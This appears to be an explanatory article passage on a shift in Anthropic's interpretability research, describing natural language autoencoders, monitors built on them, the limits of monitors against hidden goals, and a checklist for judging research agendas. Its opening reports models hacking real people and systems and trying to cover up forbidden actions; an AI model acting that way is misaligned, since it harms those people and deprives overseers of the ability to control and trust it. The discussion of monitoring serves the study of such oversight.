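- Models have misbehaved in serious ways, including hacking real people and systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.
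- Anthropic wants to anticipate how its training will affect a model's alignment.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) described a promising new tool for studying a model's internal activity. According to the paper, earlier tools produced complicated output that only specialists could read. The new tool uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the original activity from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity.

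That training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

When the team changed course, it stopped prioritising a complete account of a network, the one result that might have settled the matter. Such an account could in principle show that the network contains no hidden goal, which a monitor can't prove by failing to find one. The team kept some basic science on how models think and how they carry lessons from training into new situations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith and seven colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Two of the largest employers in the subject have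 now moved towards quick results, so other organisations need to take on the slower work.

The revision looks sensible if dangerous systems may arrive within a few years, but will look like a mistake if they take twenty. Either way, the new agenda is easier to judge than the old one, which aimed for full understanding and had no obvious intermediate milestones. By June 2028 an outsider can ask whether the team's monitors caught misbehaviour that people reading the model's output had missed, and how often the monitors raised false alarms.

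### A checklist for readers

- What result would show that the agenda had failed, and by what date?
- Is its account of the danger still right, whatever has happened to its methods?
- Would developers have adopted the method anyway because it improves their products?
- How closely do the safety scores follow general ability across different models?
- What exactly did the organisation promise, and has the wording changed since?
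- Who outside the organisation checked the results, and what evidence couldn't they see?
- Which line of work has the organisation dropped, and did it explain why?
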